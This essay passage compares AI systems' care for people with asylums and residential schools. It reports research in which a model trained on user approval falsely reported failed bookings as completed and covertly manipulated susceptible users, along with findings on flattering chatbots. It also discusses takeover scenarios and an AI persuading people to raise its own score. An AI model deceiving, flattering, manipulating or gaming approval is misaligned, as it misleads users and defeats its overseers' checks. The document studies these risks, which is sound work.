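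Country made much less difference to the models' estimates than to people's answers in the survey. After adjusting for personal circumstances, average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, while the models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of that level. The models rated Mexicans and Peruvians about as satisfied as Americans or less so, and Ethiopians and Iraqis only slightly less satisfied than Americans. Errors were generally larger in poorer countries with less internet access, which supply less of the text that models learn from.

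In another test, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave the models invented research papers claiming, for instance, that listening to unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion affects life satisfaction. Three of the four models then changed their estimates for similarly worded situations that the papers hadn't mentioned. Giving the models real findings from poorly represented countries improved their estimates but left a significant gap.

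The four models were small or mid-sized and dated from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may do better. Survey answers are also an imperfect standard, because people who have adapted to a bad situation may rate it too highly. A model could in principle notice hardship that a person has stopped reporting, but there is no sign of that here, since the models were worst at identifying people who openly said they were dissatisfied.

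### When approval is the target

Chatbot companies have the opposite problem, because they constantly collect feedback from users and train models on it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and applauding people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

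OpenAI explained in two posts that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Automated tests looked good, and users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

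OpenAI corrected this mistake within days, while the institutions took decades to correct theirs. Exit and voice account for much of the difference. Users could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before, post what they saw publicly, and switch to a competitor. But users did not all agree. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less effusive model that August, so many people asked for GPT-4o back that the company restored it for paying subscribers. They may have known what was good for them, or they may have become attached to a model that flattered them, and a company can't tell which from their requests alone.

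Withdrawal worked because everyone could see the flattery. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and their colleagues found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that such behavior is not always obvious. They trained a small language model on approval from simulated users, played by another language model, in settings such as therapy and travel booking. The booking assistant learned to claim that failed reservations had gone through, much as Lang and colleagues' theory of overseers who see only the log would predict. In the therapy setting, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded it for doing so.

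The researchers then made only 2 percent of the simulated users susceptible. The model learned to recognise these users from what they said and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest. A company that checked a random sample of 50 conversations would expect to see one susceptible user, and the average rating would look excellent. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the problem. Filtering the training data with a second model sometimes helped, but sometimes taught the first model subtler forms of manipulation. Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, or may reward different things, so the experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does.

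In a later study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. The experiments measured reactions to brief exchanges, so they can't show whether anyone's relationships suffered in the long run.

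In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and two universities analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude models, looking for replies that might distort a user's beliefs or lead her to act against her own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with greater potential for harm. An AI system classified the conversations, and it judged the potential for harm rather than harm itself. With that caution, the result suggests that user ratings are least reliable where the potential for harm is greatest, which is where a company most needs them.

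A rating at the end of a reply is also narrow feedback. A user who gets confident bad advice about her marriage may be pleased with it at first but regret it months later, when no one asks her about it again.

### What the developers' rules say

Developers now publish rules for how their models should treat users' wellbeing. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate request, to respect her right to decide matters within her own life, and to avoid both flattery and condescension. It accepts reliance that users "would endorse on reflection", so someone who wants working code need not learn to write it.

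That test resembles the substituted judgment in the Saikewicz case, but unlike Saikewicz, most users can say what they want. If a user tells the model it has misjudged her, she can expect it to take her word on most matters. The risk of misjudgment is greater for users who don't object, including people who have grown dependent on the model.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, also forbids flattery. Under a section added in October 2025, models should support users' ties to other people and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance. A model may point out that a request seems to conflict with what the user wants, but should generally accept the user's decision. Neither document makes wellbeing a score to maximise, which avoids the problem described by the omitted-attribute theorem. But a company that trains a model to follow these rules still has to measure whether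 it does.

Claude's constitution lets businesses that build products on Claude restrict what it does, but says Claude should always tell users what it can't help with so they can look for help elsewhere. A rule like this would have been valuable in an asylum. It protects users' ability to leave (exit), but their ability to object and be heard (voice) has less protection. The constitution asks Claude not to undermine correction by Anthropic, and OpenAI's rules put the company's instructions above those of developers and users. Users can stop a conversation or leave the service, but they have no formal way to appeal against the rules.

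In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave, compared their views with its rules, the Model Spec, and changed some passages where they differed. The company decided which changes to adopt. The survey asked people to judge sample answers, not how the models had affected their own lives.

A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab came closer to that. Nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT by text or voice every day for four weeks and answered questions about loneliness, time spent with other people and dependence on the chatbot. Those who used it most reported more loneliness and more dependence. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, so lonelier people may have chosen to use it more. Neither the constitution nor the Model Spec requires a company to ask such questions before it changes a model, or to act on the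 answers.

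## How far does the comparison hold for an AI far more capable than people?

A court or a company could switch off the software described in the last section. Some researchers expect AI systems that outperform people at almost every mental task, and these may be much harder to switch off. If such a system ran much of the world and cared about people to some extent, people might end up in a position like that of asylum patients. The argument for this has four steps.

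1. The AI has some care for humans.
2. It acts on its own conception of what is good for them.
3. People cannot leave its reach or overrule it.
4. So its errors about their good go uncorrected.

The fourth step doesn't quite follow from the other three, because an AI that nobody can overrule might still find and correct its own mistakes. The argument also needs the premise that nothing else would reliably correct the AI if people had no power to leave or object. The institutions provide evidence about this premise as well as the steps.

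| Finding | Step | How it bears on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum superintendents decided what counted as a recovery | 2 | Supports it, since many of them were sincere |
| Canadian politicians wanted a cheap way out of their commitments | 1 | Weakens the comparison, since their care was doubtful |
| Families at Kitamaat won a signed promise by keeping children at home | 3 | Supports it, since their power came from being able to refuse |
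| Inspectors missed abuse at Hillside, where children went home every day | 3 | Weakens it, since harm can go unnoticed without custody |
| Earle, a superintendent, exposed the inflated recovery rates | 4 | Weakens it, though care did not improve |
| Scott accepted Bryce's medical reasoning and rejected most of his remedies | 4 | Supports it, since knowing was not enough |

The second row matters most. Where officials cared little about the children, we can't infer from the harm what a caring agent would do without feedback. The asylums and the early schools for disabled people are better evidence of that.

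Writers on very capable AI have mostly used other comparisons, such as cows, horses, pets, ants and the British colonisation of Australia. Asylums and residential schools seem to be absent from the main works in the debate. The colonial comparison comes closest, but writers use it to describe a stronger society that treats the weaker one's interests as negligible, whereas the schools claimed to serve the children they harmed.

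### Would such an AI care about people?

In 2023 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI completely indifferent to people would take the energy in living things and sunlight for its own purposes, and would have a reason to stop people from building a rival. He compared people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived. The remaining horses survive because some people like them. Soares agreed that an AI that liked people in this way wouldn't kill them, but he thought that making it care even a tiny bit was almost as hard as giving it the right goals.

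Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed training from human feedback, replied that an AI takeover had roughly a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, not 99 percent. He argued mainly that the AI would give up very little by sparing people. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month, and he guessed that killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. With so little at stake, even a very weak preference for or against people would decide the matter. He put a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100 a year, and argued that humanity would willingly spend more than that on preserving the environment or respecting gods whose existence it doubts.

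A rough calculation supports him on how little it would take to provide for people. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³. A trillionth of the Sun's output would be about twenty times what humanity uses now. An AI that gave people only that share could still feed and house them far better than the Canadian government fed and housed its pupils.

Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but such an AI might not do what people wanted. People who preserve nature might also change it to suit their taste, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. An AI that preserved humanity in the same way might keep only a facsimile of it, and Soares didn't count that as letting people live.

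In a further exchange that year, Christiano objected that ordinary kindness includes asking others what they want, and that most people will try something else if the creatures they are helping strongly dislike the help. Soares was more worried about creatures whose wishes aren't consistent. They might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Institutions for disabled people changed in much this way from teaching pupils to keeping them for life, without any single decision that a parent could have refused.

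The exchange shifted Soares's view a little. He accepted at least a one in a thousand chance that an AI with goals nobody intended would keep people alive and change them to suit itself.

His 2025 book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more pessimistic. On the book's website, they write that an AI is unlikely to care about people "even a small amount" (*Resources for Chapter 5*) and that it is overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone (*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*). Not every reader considers the matter settled. Kraus (2025) titled a review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

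In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless suppose that an AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". They then give examples, not predictions, of how this could go wrong. The AI might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might govern people by the values of the 2020s for ever, however much they came to resent it. Or it might let people change but steer the changes towards its own odd preferences.

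Their list shows that the phrase can be read in many ways, but not how likely each reading is. Several of these failures would also stop if the AI changed course when people objected. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think an AI's willingness to let people correct their mistakes in building it matters much more than whether it starts with exactly the right account of human wishes. They expect this willingness to be hard to maintain as the AI becomes more capable.

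If they are right, step 1 probably fails, and the comparison with asylums is too hopeful because nobody would be left alive for the AI to look after. If Christiano is right, the AI may well keep people alive, and how it treats them depends on the next two steps.

### A tyranny for its victims' good

The novelist C. S. Lewis described the danger in step 2 in his 1949 essay *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment*, which attacked the view that the only proper reasons for punishing someone are to deter others and to cure the offender. He pointed out that the cure would be as compulsory as the punishment. If a judge gives a thief two years because he deserves them, any juror can say that this is too much. But if the aim is to cure the thief, he is held until he is cured, and only the experts treating him can say when that is. If anyone calls this unjust, the experts can answer with statistics.

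Lewis assumed the experts meant well and thought this could make things worse. He wrote that "a tyranny sincerely exercised for the good of its victims" might be the most oppressive kind. A robber baron's greed may at some point be satisfied, but those who torment their victims for the victims' own good act with the approval of their consciences and have no reason to stop.

The asylums fit this description well. Elizabeth Packard's stay had no fixed end, and superintendents cited recovery rates to show that their treatment helped. Lewis also imagined a prisoner who gets out by faking a cure. If enough prisoners did this, the experts' statistics would improve without anyone getting better.

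Lewis's argument fits the Canadian schools less well. A department that never stopped trying to do good would have paid for Stone's tuberculosis plan, but Canada's cut its spending. The argument better explains why officials took children from their parents than why the children went hungry.

*Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* (1953), published in an Australian law journal, replied to his essay, and readers still dispute the essay's logic. One objection is that someone can believe cure is the only good reason to punish and still accept limits on how it is done, such as a maximum sentence. Designers could try to give an AI similar limits, such as a rule against confining people whatever good it expects to result.

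In a letter to T. S. Eliot, quoted in Babbage's *C. S. Lewis and the Humanitarian Theory of Punishment*, Lewis called compulsory cure "vile tyranny" unless the person deserved it. This limit would protect an innocent adult, but perhaps not everyone. Lewis complained that compulsory cure put a grown man on a level with infants and "imbeciles", an old word for people with intellectual disabilities, and he seems to have accepted that others may decide for them. Custodial institutions justified their power by classing people among those for whom others may decide.

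To a sufficiently capable AI, every adult might seem to belong in custodial care, like the toddler to whom Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would not give an off switch. The AI could be right about the gap in ability and still be wrong to override people, since even someone who reasons poorly may reliably refuse what harms her.

### What a capable AI might do better

A very capable AI might not need to ask people what they want. The matron at Bethlem didn't know how the women in the basement slept, but an AI with good sensors would, and it might notice from a patient's walk that she was in pain before she mentioned it. It could also judge whether Tom was telling the truth at Winterbourne View without discounting his account because he wanted to go home.

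A far more capable AI could still fail as Scott did, by knowing about the harm and doing little. It could infer what people want without being bound by their wishes. A superintendent may understand that a patient wants to leave, but she can't leave until he chooses to open the door or someone can make him. An AI might also understand the wish and treat it as a symptom.

An AI that can read wishes may also be able to change them. Suppose an AI runs the school in a village of 100 people and scores itself by how many of them have what they want. Forty are content with this and sixty want to run the school themselves, so its score is 40. Handing the school back would raise the score to 60, but keeping it and persuading fifty of the sixty to prefer this arrangement would raise the score to 90. Persuasion gives the highest score even though the AI has read everyone's wishes correctly, and a survey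 afterwards would show 90 percent approval.

The Canadian schools had a similar aim. Officials separated children from their parents so that the children would grow up wanting a different life. If the schools had worked as intended, many of their former pupils might have approved of them.

An AI could instead use the wishes people had before it began to influence them. That would remove its reason to persuade the villagers, but it would also hold people to their old opinions, which is one of the failures on Yudkowsky and Soares's list. People often change their minds for good reasons, because of a book, a teacher or an argument with a friend. Nobody has a rule that reliably separates such changes from manipulation, although some cases are clearly manipulation, such as an AI hiding the school's exam results.

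Another difference is that an AI might be free of the shortage, cruelty and self-interest that caused much of the harm in custodial institutions. Such an AI wouldn't seal the dormitory windows to save fuel or hit a boy because it was tired. Removing these causes would probably have prevented many of the deaths from tuberculosis.

But a Canadian government with unlimited money would still have taken children from their families and suppressed their languages, because those were its aims. American states that believed disabled people needed protection would still have kept them for life, though in better buildings. Winterbourne View was well funded and Spitz's foundling home was clean, yet both harmed the people in their care.

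An AI might also have goals of its own that compete with people's wishes, and these would work much like self-interest. Christiano thought conflict between AI systems was the most likely cause of human extinction after an AI takeover. A system fighting a rival might need to grab resources quickly, and could lose if it slowed down to protect people.

An AI that did all the work would never lose its temper with a resident, but replacing the staff would also remove the kind of people who spoke out. Lomax, the nursing assistant XY at Ely, Michael Wilkins at Willowbrook and the nurse at Winterbourne View all worked in the places they complained about. Wilkins, a young doctor, kept his key and let in a television crew.

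The people an AI serves may shape its idea of what is good for them, while asylum patients seldom had that influence on their doctors. Language models learn from human writing and from people's ratings. Christiano argued that AI systems learn in conditions where being kind to people is an advantage. But he accepted that a system trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious disadvantage would eventually stop being kind.

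The people who shape an AI are also not the same as those it affects. Users who rated ChatGPT's answers helped make it flatter everyone, including people who never rated one. Similarly, Canadian voters could influence the department that ran the schools, but most First Nations people couldn't vote. And influence during training doesn't guarantee influence later. The families at Shoal Lake won their conditions in 1902 before they sent their children to the new school, but after that they needed a way to make the school keep to those conditions.

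### When institutions stop needing people

Step 3 could come true without any AI seizing power. In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually lose their influence as machines replace them as workers, officials, artists and companions, a process they call gradual disempowerment. They believe that economies, states and cultures have served human interests reliably only because these systems needed people to take part. For example, a government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably content. If its revenue came from machines, it would lose that reason to care what its citizens thought.

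Custodial institutions partly support this. The school at Kitamaat gave way to parents because it needed their children, while asylums received public money whatever their patients thought. But being needed gave people leverage only when they could withhold what the institution needed. The Canadian schools depended on pupils for their grants and much of their labour, but officials threatened to prosecute parents who refused to send their children, and the pupils had no say. On this evidence, governments that could compel people to work might treat them badly long before machines replaced them.

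Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for including only feedback that reinforces the dangers and leaving out feedback that checks them, such as resistance. In his view, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. He thinks the expectation of very capable AI could cause major upheaval before the technology arrives.

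People in care and their families did fight back, so Jedlička has a point. But they often won only with help from an outsider with power over the institution, such as a judge or a minister. Every asylum and school belonged to a larger society that it did not control. If AI systems also ran the courts, newspapers and ministries, people would have nobody comparable to turn to, so the comparison understates the danger in this respect.

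The timing of resistance therefore matters, because people can effectively threaten to withhold their work and votes only while companies and governments still need them. Not everyone will want to object, though. Jedlička lists attachment among the social forces that will shape the future of AI, and the users who persuaded OpenAI to restore GPT-4o were objecting to the loss of an AI system.

### What people would have to keep

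If this argument is right, people would need to keep a practical way to leave the care of any such AI, the power to make complaints it must act on, a say in how it measures their welfare, and observers it doesn't control.

People have a usable exit only if they can go somewhere the AI doesn't run and live there. Parents on many Canadian reserves had nowhere else to send their children, because the government hadn't built the schools it had promised. To keep an exit from a very capable AI, people would have to go on running farms, clinics and schools themselves, even when the AI could run them better and more cheaply.

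Anyone who chose to live that way would have worse medicine, and so would their children, who had no choice. India forbids outsiders to land on North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants drive off visitors. The ban respects their wish to be left alone, but it also means nobody can treat them for curable diseases.

An exit is of little use to people who can't move without help, like the patients in English hospitals who are ready to leave but have no suitable housing or care. An exit can also hurt those who stay. Hirschman's railway lost the customers who would have complained most. Similarly, a community that loses its angriest members to the farms outside might become easier for an AI to ignore.

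A complaint binds an AI if the AI has to stop until someone else decides the matter. Stopping delays or prevents some actions that would have done good. In the care-home example, if the agent's estimates are right, obeying a resident who errs a tenth of the time earns 0.8 points less per decision than studying her and then acting without her consent. If the estimates are wrong, obeying protects her. The "fully updated" agent described earlier, which believes it has learned everything people can teach it, would count only the loss. The requirement to stop would have to hold even when the AI disagreed with it, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

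Complaints could also overwhelm the people who decide them. If an AI took a million decisions a day and people objected to one in a thousand, the 1,000 daily cases would need 500 full-time reviewers at half a day's work each. The obvious way to save money is to let the AI sort the complaints, but it would then be handling complaints about itself, as the acting manager at Winterbourne View did when he handled the nurse's warning about his own hospital. One person's objection can also block something others need, such as a repair to the water supply. And infants and people who can't communicate would still depend on someone else to complain for them.

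People could also choose the measure by which the AI judges their welfare. Asylum patients might have preferred to count months at home rather than recoveries. But choosing well takes time and information, and the Ugandan villagers without report cards lacked the information. If the AI provides such information, it can influence what people choose. People will also disagree. Most residents of a home might vote for locked doors because the locks make them feel safer, while a few might find the locks unbearable.

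A measure that people choose for themselves is still subject to Goodhart's law. If the residents forget to include family contact, a powerful optimiser will sacrifice it just as readily as if a manager had forgotten it, so the residents would need to be able to revise the measure in time to prevent the loss.

Outside observers need information that the AI doesn't supply, as Medicare's auditors had when they compared nursing homes' reports with hospital bills. They might examine people's health themselves, or interview people somewhere the AI can't listen. This costs money and reduces privacy, since an observer who checks how a family is doing has to look into its life.

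Observers also have to understand what they find. The Commissioners in Lunacy who visited Lancaster Moor relied on case books that the asylum's own staff wrote, and people auditing a very capable AI might come to depend on its explanations in the same way.

A second AI could do the checking, if a different organisation built it and it gained nothing from the first one's success. But if developers trained both systems on much the same text, both might misunderstand people in the same ways. Rival AI systems could also let someone badly treated by one turn to another. They are a dangerous safeguard, though, because they could lead to the conflict between AI systems that Christiano feared.
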